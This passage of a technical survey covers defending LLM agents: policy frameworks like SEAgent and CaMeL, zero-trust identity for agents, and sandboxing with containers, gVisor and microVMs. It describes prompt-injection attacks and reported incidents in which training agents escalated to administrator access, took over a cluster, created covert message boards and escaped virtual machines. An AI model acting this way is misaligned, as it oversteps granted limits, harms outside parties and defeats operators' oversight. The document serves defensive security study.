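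Under *mandatory access control*, an administrator sets system-wide rules that individual programs cannot change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents with a framework called SEAgent. Each tool has fixed labels that record, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its effects are, and whether its output could contain unfiltered text from outside. As the agent works, SEAgent graphs how information moves between the user, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths.

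One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write if unfiltered text from an external source came earlier in the path. Another prevents the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. The second rule could have stopped the leak of the salary letter, because it depends on what the agent has already read.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured task completion on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so SEAgent may also have blocked legitimate AgentDojo tasks without this showing in the results. On API-Bank, the agent got 74.7% of one-tool tasks right with SEAgent and 70.3% without it. For two-tool tasks, it got 71.3% right with SEAgent and 79.3% without it. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks with one or two tools and about 5% of those with three or more.

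The rule about unfiltered text would probably block the Lisbon booking, because email is a source of unfiltered text and buying a ticket is a sensitive action. The administrator could have SEAgent ask the user instead of refusing, which would let the booking go ahead if the user approved but add a prompt to almost every booking. Labelling email as trusted would remove both the prompt and the protection. Ji and colleagues suggest a similar fix for two tasks that were wrongly blocked after the agent looked something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or making an appointment. They say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent such errors, but anyone can edit Wikipedia.

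Hostile text cannot change SEAgent's rules, so an attacker would have to find a mislabelled tool or a path that no rule covers. An uncovered path matters more in SEAgent than in Progent, because SEAgent allows a call when no rule matches. Ji and colleagues' main tests used the benchmarks' standard attacks, which do not search for mislabelled tools or uncovered paths.

### CaMeL: untrusted text cannot change the plan

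CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses one language model to choose actions and another to read untrusted text (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The first, a privileged model, sees the user's request but no emails or web pages, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second, a quarantined model, extracts information from the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

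For the Lisbon trip, the program would find Ana's message, use the quarantined model to extract the dates, search for flights, book one and email the itinerary. Text in Ana's message could change the dates the quarantined model returns and affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it could not add a step that forwards the inbox.

Hostile text can still do harm by changing the data that a plan uses. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated home where the owner asked it to give door access to a relative whose ID was in a message. CaMeL made the right plan, but hostile text in the message changed the ID, and the wrong person got access. As a second defence for such cases, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy can use these records to block a call. When an attacker tries to alter a name or an amount, CaMeL's protection therefore depends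 on how good these policies are.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness. The researchers connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. The coordinating agent received hostile text from a database agent and correctly treated it as data, but then included it in a message to a third agent. The third agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted instruction and sent job applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent followed its own rules, but the system as a whole did not keep data and instructions apart.

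Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate shows that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the weakness, and an attacker who knew about it might succeed much more often. These tests used no policies on data, so they measure only the protection of the plan.

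Multi-CaMeL made agents complete fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved. One would expect this of a design that requires a model to plan ahead without seeing the data. The planner still cannot write the steps for some requests, such as "do whatever Ana's email asks", because it never reads the email. Progent can handle this request by expanding the policy, but each expansion then needs approval. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also criticises the fixed division into two models as rigid, and shows that CaMeL can miss small information leaks that arise from which branch of a program runs.

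### When permitted actions add up to harm

Most of these designs can't easily prevent the agent from booking the five plane tickets, because the harm depends on what the agent has already done. Progent's policy-writing model could remove the booking permission after the first attempt, and the solver would accept the change automatically, but the model isn't required to propose it.

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before the agent makes any call. Its rules can refer to order and time, such as requiring confirmation before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, or requiring that every open incident is eventually closed. If a rule forbids booking twice, CaMeLoT could reject a plan that retries the booking in a loop, give the model an example of how the plan breaks the rule, and let it try again. However, CaMeLoT treats a loop as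 if it could repeat any number of times, so it may also reject a safe plan.

A simpler approach is to prohibit certain combinations of permissions. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes such prohibitions alongside limits for each role and a classifier that identifies the current task. A company could use the prohibitions to prevent an agent from having all three parts of the lethal trifecta described earlier. Permissions also need to end when the agent no longer needs them. *CreepScope* (2026) argues that authorising each call correctly is different from maintaining least privilege over time, because an agent can keep a permission long after it last needed it.

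Combinations of permissions are harder to see when different agents hold them. Suppose the travel assistant can file expense claims and another agent can approve them. Neither can pay out money alone, but a false claim from the first could lead the second to approve a payment. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that a security team should consider what an agent can reach through other agents as well as through its own permissions, a principle it calls *least autonomy*.

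His method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The arrow stays only if their permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. For two different resources, the distance is

*F* × 2^−(2*D*+1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. If only the company as a whole contains both resources, *D* is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. If they belong to the same department, one level down, it is between 0.125 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore keep links between departments and drop those within one. The team then follows the arrows to find dangerous combinations, such as an agent that can influence the approval of its own requests.

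Parisel presents this as a way to review a design before deployment, to be used alongside checks on each call. He illustrates it with a fictional company and has not shown that it would prevent real incidents. The method could also miss the kind of message board that OpenAI's agents built. Two agents whose only permissions are on the same server have a distance of zero, so any threshold above zero would remove the link between them.

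### The people who approve requests

All these designs sometimes need a person to decide. Zhu and colleagues describe how products handled this in late 2025. Claude required approval for every call to a custom tool, OpenAI's Codex required it only for riskier actions such as network access, and connectors in ChatGPT and Claude required it once, when the user set them up. Frequent prompts give people more chances to notice a problem but also get them into the habit of approving without reading.

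Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate the burden of confirmation prompts. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

These figures measure how often the software asks for approval. Both evaluations used simulated or scripted users, so neither measured how often a real person approves a harmful request. Progent's results cover only the extremes, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding when every expansion is approved and none when an ideal reviewer checks each one. Real users probably fall between the two. If 99 out of 100 requests are legitimate, a person who approves everything will be right 99 times and have little warning before the mistake.

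A permission prompt can leave the user without a sensible answer if it covers too many actions at once. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a hostile instruction to delete the email afterwards. MiniScope then asks the user to grant full access to Gmail, including sending and deleting. Refusing would prevent the deletion, but also the reply the user wanted. A user in a hurry might well agree. Separate requests for sending and deleting would make the choice clearer but add another prompt.

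In a training sandbox, nobody can answer permission prompts from thousands of rollouts, so the practical choice is to refuse every expansion of an agent's permissions automatically. On AgentDojo, Progent was slightly more secure with this setting than when every expansion was approved. But all the attacks in these experiments came from outsiders. Ji and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent will not exceed its permissions unless hostile input leads it to, and the incidents of 2026 show that this assumption is unsafe for agents under training. A checker outside the model blocks a forbidden call whatever the reason for it, but these experiments do not show how well the policies would withstand an agent that spends hours looking for a gap.

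Narrow permissions can also close one route while leaving others open. A read-only login for OpenAI's package mirror would have closed the route that agents used for their first message board and still allowed every legitimate installation. However, the July boards relied on other features of the same server.

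## What does zero trust change for agents and training clusters?

Least privilege limits what an agent may do, but something still has to check which agent is making a request and whether its permissions still apply. Many organisations made that check once, at the edge of their network, and internal systems then accepted most requests from anyone inside. An attacker who got past the edge could move easily from machine to machine. Zero trust puts the check in front of each resource instead.

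The attack on Hugging Face shows the weakness of the older design. Network-level controls protected the company's code repositories. According to OpenAI, once its agents had credentials for Hugging Face's private network, they connected an outside machine to it and took data that those controls would otherwise have blocked.

### Following one request

Rose and colleagues describe an architecture in which a *policy decision point* decides whether to allow a request, and a *policy enforcement point* between the requester and the resource carries out the decision. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes and logs each decision, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the connection by sending commands to the enforcement point. These commands travel on a separate channel from the application's data.

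Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same security check and nobody checks them again. They call this area an *implicit trust zone* and want it to be as small as possible.

A developer called Mia assigns ticket 212 to the accounting company's coding agent from the earlier example, and the agent needs to save a fix in the code repository.

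1. When the run starts, an identity service checks what software is running and issues a credential that names this run and expires after 15 minutes.
2. The harness sends the fix and the credential towards the repository. A gateway, which is the enforcement point, holds the request.
3. The policy engine confirms that the credential is genuine and looks up what this run may do for Mia. It can also consider whether the agent's machine lacks security updates or has behaved unusually.
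4. The engine approves the request and logs its decision. The policy administrator tells the gateway to open the connection.
5. The repository saves the fix.
6. The agent then tries to read the customer database. Its access to the repository counts for nothing here, so the engine makes a new decision and refuses.

Rose and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how often the engine should decide. Their definition of zero trust refers to decisions for each request, but one of their seven tenets calls for access to be granted for each session and allows a check made "sometime recently". The difference is usually minor for a person editing a document but matters more for an agent, which can take hundreds of actions in a run and read hostile text between any two of them. A company could use one decision for several routine reads and require a new one each time the agent tries to write,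 delete or spend money.

### What agents add

The Frontier Model Forum points out that existing identity standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated principal. An agent's request involves at least two principals, the agent and the person it works for. People often merge the two by giving the agent their password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a staff blog post from August 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

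What should count as one agent is less obvious. If the identity belongs to a model or product, thousands of simultaneous runs will look the same in the logs. A separate identity for each run is more useful to investigators, provided the record also includes the model version and who or what started the run.

**Short-lived credentials.** An API key is a fixed code that a program sends with its requests, and anyone who has a copy can use it. The same is true of a *bearer token*, a credential that a service accepts from whoever presents it. According to the NIST post, people often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset would probably have been useless if they had expired within an hour.

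Another protection, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a secret key that the client uses to sign its requests, so a stolen token is useless without the key. The SPIFFE standard covers how software first gets a credential. It gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and an implementation called SPIRE checks the program before issuing one, so the developer doesn't need to store a permanent password inside the container.

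**Delegation that narrows.** Let *U* be the set of actions Mia may take, *A* the set the company allows its coding agent, and *T* the set that ticket 212 requires. The agent should receive only the actions that belong to all three:

*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

If the coding agent passes the testing to another agent with its own limit *B* and a subtask that requires *S*, that agent should receive

*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* ∩ *B* ∩ *S*

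Each step of delegation can remove permitted actions but never add any. Mia might have write access to 40 repositories, the coding agent to one, and the testing agent to none, because it only needs to read the code. If the testing agent instead used its own full permissions for anyone who asked, it could become a confused deputy.

The credential should also record the whole chain, so that the log shows the testing agent was acting for the coding agent, which was acting for Mia. It should not outlast the credential it came from, or the testing agent could keep working after Mia had cancelled the job. Transaction Tokens, a specification that the NIST post describes as emerging, is meant to carry this kind of information from one service to the next. Another specification, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission for a specific action instead of a broad scope.

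Agents that communicate should use **mutual authentication**, in which each proves its identity to the other. On OpenAI's package server, an agent that found a note had no reliable way to know who wrote it. But an authenticated message can still be unsafe to follow. In the CaMeL experiment described earlier, the genuine coordinating agent passed on a hostile instruction. For training rollouts that are meant to be separate, it is more useful to block all contact between them, which services can do only if they can distinguish the rollouts.

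All of this fails if the agent can obtain its user's password. The NIST post warns that an agent could request the password through a legitimate feature for asking the user questions, and then impersonate the user.

### Which official guidance is final?

"Zero Trust Architecture" (Rose et al.), finalized in August 2020, includes applications and other non-human entities among the subjects that request access, but it predates today's agents.

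NIST's work on agent identity is at a much earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is a draft concept paper for a possible demonstration project. Much of it consists of questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The initial project would cover agents inside a company and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session, reported more than 600 formal responses to the paper and still described the project as planned.

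NIST staff have published two blog posts, the August one and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), from October. Neither is formal guidance. The August post referred to a draft on managing tokens, and NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens on 15 September.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* deals with agents more broadly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released it on 1 May with five partner agencies from the US and allied countries (CISA, 2026). When announcing it, CISA named privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks.

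*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (version 1.0, October 2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers training clusters. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The guidance treats zero-trust controls and credential management as established good practice, and adds that developers should use single-use infrastructure where possible and limit communication between agents to intended channels.

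Identity systems for agents are also uneven in practice. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that many identity systems cannot yet give answers as detailed as users and agents expect. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

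### Shared and per-run credentials in a training cluster

A shared login, like the one for OpenAI's package mirror, is easy to set up and seems harmless if all the workloads need the same packages. The table compares it with issuing a separate credential for each run.

| | One shared credential | One credential per run |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The log shows that some run used the login | The log names the run, so investigators can go straight to its transcript |
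| Revocation | Cancelling the login cuts off every run that uses it | Operators can cut off one run and leave the others working |
| Reach | Every run can do whatever any of them needs to do | Each run can do only what its own task requires |

Separate credentials do not automatically limit what each run can reach. If 10,000 runs have separate credentials that all permit writing to the same folder, the agents can still use it to leave each other messages, although each message can now be traced to the run that wrote it.

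In the attack on Hugging Face, some credentials gave agents much more access than others. One agent obtained a temporary credential for a single worker machine. The agent could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its broader requests. Another agent found a credential for an access-management tool. This credential revealed about 54 internal destinations and gave the agent administrator-level read access to a cluster.

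Agents can also undermine attribution by sharing their credentials, as OpenAI's agents did with credentials they found. A run that used another run's credential would appear in the log under the other run's name. Tying the credential to a secret key helps only if the agent cannot copy the key too. The platform can keep both the credential and the key outside the sandbox and attach the credential to each request after the request leaves the sandbox, so that the agent has neither to share.

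Revoking a credential does not stop the run that held it, so the agent may keep working and look for another way in. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task, which would let responders stop the activity itself.

### Would this have prevented the July incident?

Zero trust would have replaced the shared login with separate credentials for each run. Making the shared login read-only would have been enough to prevent the first message board, but separate credentials would also have made it easier to identify a run that probed the server.

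It would also have removed some anonymous access that survived OpenAI's repairs. On 9 July the rebuilt package server issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Agents failed to turn these into administrator access, but on 19 July agents took over a research cluster after finding a signing key in a part of the server's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The server used this key to mark administrator tokens as genuine.

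Zero trust gives much less protection against a flaw in the service that checks the credentials. In June, a fault in the part of the server that renewed tokens let agents turn the shared login into administrator access. The server accepted the resulting token as valid, so rechecking it on every request would have made no difference. Separate credentials for each run might not have helped either, since agents could have used the fault to upgrade one of those instead.

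Losing the signing key was worse. An agent with the key can create a valid administrator token at any time, so short token lifetimes don't stop it. During the July response, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. But anyone who has the key can still make new credentials after accounts are removed, so the only remedy is to replace the key.

A fuller version of the design would have helped somewhat more. OpenAI's package server stored the packages, issued tokens and checked them, so a flaw in that one program could defeat its access control. A separate gateway and policy engine in front of the server could have refused every administrative request from an evaluation run, whatever token came with it. That would probably have blocked the route agents used in June, but it might not have blocked the one they used on 13 July, which relied on a flaw in how the server processed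 packages. A gateway has to let package requests through, and it may not be able to tell a harmful one from a normal one.

The separate policy engine would then become the most valuable target in the cluster. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to their architecture. As a small program with one job, the engine should be easier to secure than a large package server, but it will still have flaws. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and misconfigurations, and that has to include flaws in the identity system.

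Other weaknesses lie largely outside the design. For example, better attribution would not necessarily have changed the responders' decision in June to let the run continue. Identity records can still provide useful warnings. OpenAI's investigation started with an alert on 19 July about unusual identity-related activity by the package server's accounts.

Zero trust protects only an organisation's own resources. Rose and colleagues say their tenets do not apply to anonymous public services, and the German wiki that OpenAI's agents edited was outside OpenAI's identity system. An operator can protect such sites only by controlling what leaves its own network.

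### Costs and failures

Giving each run its own identity requires a very large number of credentials. Suppose a developer runs three million rollouts in 30 days, each lasting ten hours, and renews credentials every 15 minutes. Each rollout needs 40 credentials, which makes 120 million, or about 46 per second. Software can issue them at that rate. It is harder to decide what access each kind of task needs and to keep the access rules up to date as researchers change the tasks.

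If checking each request took 10 milliseconds, an agent that made 2,000 requests would lose only 20 seconds over a run of several hours. But the processors that train a model exchange data far too often for the system to check every message, so a cluster would have to authenticate those connections when they open and accept a larger implicit trust zone.

The policy service can also fail. If the gateways refuse everything when they cannot reach it, an outage stops work across the cluster. A service available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the gateways allow everything instead, an agent can switch off the control by overloading the service. This is a realistic concern, because agents' heavy traffic brought down OpenAI's package server in early July.

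A common compromise is to let gateways reuse recent access decisions for a few minutes. A training cluster can then keep working through a short outage of the policy service, but a revoked run may keep its access until the stored decision expires. It seems reasonable to accept that risk for package downloads but to refuse administrative requests whenever the service is unavailable.

Zero trust can make deployed agents less convenient for users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that revoking permissions after each task is awkward when the task recurs, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox. Older systems are also a difficulty, since Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security. In a training cluster, a persistent agent is likely to find the services that still trust anything inside the network.

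Even a system without these faults will approve a harmful request if the agent has permission to make it. The travel assistant that bought five plane tickets would have passed every identity check. The policy engine can take unusual behaviour into account, but an agent's normal behaviour is varied, and in a cybersecurity test it includes hacking. NIST, NSA and CISA count it as an incident when an agent breaches an "explicit or implicit" policy without being instructed to, but a policy engine can enforce only written rules.

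## How much separation do containers and virtual machines give?

Isolation limits how far code can get if it attacks the computer it is running on. A policy engine can refuse an agent's request for data, but it cannot stop such an attack. Unless the agent runs on a separate machine, its environment shares something with the host, and a flaw in the shared part may let the agent escape.

The most important shared part is usually the kernel. A program has to make a *system call* to the kernel to open a file or a network connection, and a bug in how the kernel handles one of these calls can give the program control of the whole machine.

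*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives approximate start-up times for the first four methods in the table, but does not explain how the figures for gVisor and Firecracker were obtained. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) says ordinary virtual machines take seconds to start.

| Method | Still shared with the host | What a flaw in the shared part could expose | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
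| Kernel rules around one program | The whole kernel, and any files the rules allow | The host and everything on it | 6–30 ms |
| Container | The kernel, apart from any blocked system calls | The host and every other container on it | 300 ms |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A small set of system calls | The host, if the attacker takes over gVisor first | 200 ms |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hypervisor and a few simulated devices | The host and every other microVM on it | 100 ms |
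| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and often dozens of simulated devices | The host and every other virtual machine on it | Seconds |
| Separate hardware | Networks, storage and management systems | Whatever those systems can reach | – |

The first five methods also share the processor. This allows *side channels*, which leak information through indirect signs such as how long an operation takes.

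### Kernel rules around a single program

The lightest method leaves the program on the host and has the kernel refuse some of its actions. Sandlock, a Linux tool from May 2026, gives the kernel fixed rules, such as which folders a command may write to. A supervisor program outside the sandbox decides cases that depend on circumstances, such as which website the command is contacting. The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through, such as by cutting off the network when installation finishes and tests begin.

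Rules in the kernel cover every program that a command starts, whereas a harness cannot monitor a script once it is running, as NVIDIA points out.

Wang and Zheng assume that a sandboxed command may run an attacker's code or read an attacker's data. They trust the host's kernel, the supervisor and the harness. Their threat model leaves out kernel flaws, side channels, attackers who already have special privileges on the machine, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. The exclusion of kernel flaws matters most here, because such a flaw is the obvious way out of this kind of sandbox.

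The benchmarks ran on a modest workstation with 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command, while the total time in Docker, the most common container software, was about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. A Redis database ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it, but reached about 76% of that speed in Docker. When Sandlock's supervisor had to check each network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a negligible delay for an agent that waits seconds for a language model to reply.

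Sandlock also passed all ten checks of whether it enforced its rules, though none of them involved a determined attempt to break it. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM for hostile workloads from several customers on one machine. A training cluster full of persistent agents is closer to that case than to a developer's laptop.

### Containers and gVisor

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but its system calls still go directly to the host's kernel. An operator can block some of these calls, but this may break software that needs them. Agache and colleagues cite research showing that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A sandbox for arbitrary coding tasks therefore has to leave much of the kernel exposed.

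gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles the container's system calls itself, and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would normally have to take over gVisor and then find another flaw within reach of those few calls.

According to gVisor's *Security Model*, gVisor can do little about hardware flaws, and a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture". *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports that gVisor sandboxes started from the same image may share files on the host, which creates a timing side channel. Two supposedly separate rollouts could in principle use such a channel to communicate, although the agents in this year's incidents found much easier ways to do so.

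How much gVisor slows a program depends heavily on what the program does. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* reports almost no slowdown for pure calculation and a twofold slowdown for simple system calls. Programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower, which could be a serious problem for a coding agent that installs thousands of small files.

The slowdown from gVisor matters much less for an agent that mainly waits for a model. In the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor slowed sequential file reads by 20–40% and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

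### Virtual machines and separate hardware

If the agent's code takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine, it does not immediately control the host. The remaining risk is in the hypervisor and the software that simulates devices such as disks and network cards.

Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, minimizes that software. It has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a widely used program for running full virtual machines. QEMU can simulate more than 40 devices, while Firecracker offers little beyond a disk, a network connection and a serial port. Firecracker also runs inside a restrictive sandbox of its own, in case an agent takes over the Firecracker process. Both programs normally depend on KVM, a part of the Linux kernel with another 120,000 lines. A flaw in KVM could expose every microVM on a machine, and Amazon runs hundreds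 or thousands of them on each one.

A Firecracker microVM boots in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, and one host can start up to 150 per second. Firecracker gives up features to achieve this. As of 2020, it did not support graphics processors and could not run Windows without major changes, and its disk access was much slower than the hardware allowed. Amazon also turns off a processor feature that lets two tasks share a core, to reduce side channels.

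Full virtual machines support far more software but are slower and can be awkward in a product. The first version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, ran the whole agent inside one, so the assistant was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company later moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine's boundary also blocked customers' security software, so the people meant to monitor Claude could not see what it did inside.

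Jobs that run on separate hardware don't share a kernel, hypervisor or processor. Cloud companies rent out whole machines for this purpose, but this is expensive for small jobs. A server with 1 TB of memory has room for about 8,000 jobs of 128 MB each, by Agache and colleagues' figures, and a company that gave each job its own server would lose that sharing. Jobs on separate hardware can also still be connected through shared services. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server on the network, so using a separate computer for each run would not have closed that route.

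### The start-up cost of a million rollouts

By Wang and Zheng's figures, a microVM starts in 100 milliseconds and a container in 300, so replacing containers with microVMs would save about 56 hours of combined waiting over a million rollouts. These figures probably overstate the advantage of microVMs, because the container figure includes preparing the files and the microVM figure may cover little more than booting.

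A more cautious estimate assumes that containers start instantly and that every microVM takes the full 125 milliseconds. The added time is then

1,000,000 × 0.125 s = 125,000 s ≈ 35 hours

If each rollout lasts one minute, the million rollouts take about 16,700 hours in total, so microVMs add 0.2%. Full virtual machines that took three seconds to start would add about 830 hours, or 5%.

The developer can hide even the smaller delay by booting microVMs in advance, as Amazon does. On average, it needs a reserve equal to the rate at which rollouts start multiplied by the boot time. A million rollouts a day is about 11.6 per second, which gives 11.6 × 0.125 ≈ 1.4, so two spare microVMs would be enough on average. If each rollout lasts one minute, about 700 would be running at any moment. At 5 MB of extra memory per microVM, they would add about 3.5 GB across the cluster.

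Start-up time is therefore a poor reason to stay with containers, but compatibility is a better one. In tests of five sandbox products for coding agents, *SideKernel* (2026) found that two passed 19 of 23 capability tests and the other three passed only 12. One of the top two was SideKernel itself, which its own developers were testing, but even the top two failed four tests. Firecracker also needs access to the processor's virtualisation features, and Amazon runs it on whole physical machines, so a developer that rents ordinary cloud servers might have to rent a different kind.

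### Can a virtual machine hold a skilled attacker?

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes a benchmark of 18 scenarios in which a model tries to escape a container. AISI ran each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escaped would still be confined. The models reliably escaped containers with common configuration mistakes. None solved the hardest scenarios, which AISI thinks would take an experienced professional one or two hours. Every successful escape used a publicly known flaw. But the models were older than today's, and they did better when AISI let them reason longer.

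In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Dinaburg (2026) reports that a cyber-capable OpenAI model escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times by his count, even after he had updated the software. He concludes that people can no longer assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

That conclusion seems right, although the test involved one computer and a model that had been told to escape, so it does not estimate how often an agent would try to escape unprompted. The virtual machine also ran on general-purpose software, so the test does not show whether the model could have escaped from Firecracker. Firecracker exposes much less code to attack, but it may still be unsafe because it relies on the same part of the Linux kernel.

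Other engineers still build on virtual machines. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes, two months after Dinaburg's test, a sandbox that uses Firecracker, chosen as the strongest boundary that starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. Anthropic reported in May that the hypervisors, gVisor and kernel filters in its products had been dependable, and that the failures were in components it wrote itself. This is useful evidence about everyday use, but few agents in those products would have spent hours trying to break a hypervisor.

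*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) describes existing sandboxes and virtual machines as insufficient, but proposes using two virtual machines for each agent. The agent works in one, and the other handles all its file and network requests, holds its credentials and keeps the log. The processor and its firmware separate the two from each other and from the host. An agent that took complete control of its own virtual machine would still have to go through the second one to reach anything outside.

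Airlock's prototype slowed file access and short network messages by less than 15%, but cut network bandwidth by half or more. These figures come from a development board that only approximates the intended hardware. The design also shifts trust to the firmware and the second virtual machine, and a flaw in either could defeat it.

The two views are compatible if a virtual machine is one layer among several. It still contains weaker agents, accidental damage and most malicious packages, and it can delay a stronger agent. A delay of several hours would outlast a one-minute rollout but would help much less against an agent that runs for a day. Even then, the delay is useful only if someone outside the virtual machine can detect the attack and stop the run. For tests of models with strong cyber skills, it makes sense to use a minimal virtual machine on a host that holds nothing valuable and to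 install security updates quickly.

### What no wall prevents

Suppose the accounting company puts its coding agent in a microVM but leaves the deployment token inside. The agent can use the token to release harmful code to every customer without attacking the microVM, so stronger isolation would not help. Abdollahi and colleagues state that their design does not cover the misuse of services an agent is authorised to use.

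In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code what looked like routine instructions. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. Claude had no particular reason to be suspicious, because the request came from its own user. The failure was letting the agent read credentials that its task did not require.

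Claude Cowork had a related weakness. Its designers had assumed that any traffic to Anthropic's own service was safe. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send a user's documents through that service to a stranger's account. Anthropic comments that "the sandbox worked perfectly", even though it did not stop the data from leaving. The company now checks whose account a request uses as well as its destination.

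As in a training cluster, operators can reduce this risk by keeping credentials outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends using a proxy program that adds credentials to approved requests. The agent can't see the credentials but can still misuse them through any request the proxy accepts, so something also has to check what the agent is doing.

### Checking actions as well as confining code

KNOX combines both kinds of control. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, designed it for regulators who need to test a model without seeing its weights. It runs inside a *trusted execution environment*, where the hardware protects the memory even from the host's operating system. This protects the model from the host, whereas an ordinary sandbox protects the host from the model. KNOX therefore needs further controls on the agent:

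1. A planning model reads the user's request before the agent sees any untrusted text, and lists the exact tool calls it expects.
2. A monitor compares each call with the next one on the list and blocks any that differ.
3. Kernel rules limit the system calls that the tools can make while they run.
4. KNOX records each decision in a log that the hardware signs, so that several regulators can check it independently.

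In 100 tests of unauthorised system calls, KNOX's monitor alone prevented 74%. The rest came from inside a tool that was already running, where the monitor could not detect them. With the kernel rules added, KNOX prevented all 100. The additional checks took less than 1% of running time, on top of the overhead of less than 7% that earlier benchmarks found for the protected hardware itself. Side channels remain a weakness.

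Such a strict list would be impractical for a coding agent, which has to change its plan whenever a test fails. Duddu and colleagues accept this because a regulator can use the share of blocked actions as a test result. They also suggest that KNOX could contain incidents like OpenAI's by allowing network calls only when a task needs them. But OpenAI's agents had a legitimate reason to contact the package server, so that rule alone would probably not have blocked that route.

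An agent that uses a web browser needs a different check, because a virtual machine does not stop it from deleting email in an account where its user is logged in. Restricting individual browser actions is unreliable. In preliminary experiments reported in *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent barred from opening a site directly still reached it another way.

CellMate is a Chrome extension that checks the requests the browser sends to websites, which have clearer meanings than clicks. Each website supplies a map of what its requests do, such as which one places an order, so a policy can, for example, allow only orders below $50. A language model chooses the policy for each task, and the best models chose correctly more than 94% of the time. CellMate blocked the prompt injections in the WASP benchmark and increased latency by 7.25–15%.

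CellMate trusts the browser and assumes the agent cannot change its settings or read local files. It does not track where information came from, so an agent allowed to post comments could include private data in one. It also needs a map for every site, and Meng and colleagues are relying on the websites to write and publish these maps.

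## Can a training environment be cut off from the internet and stay useful?

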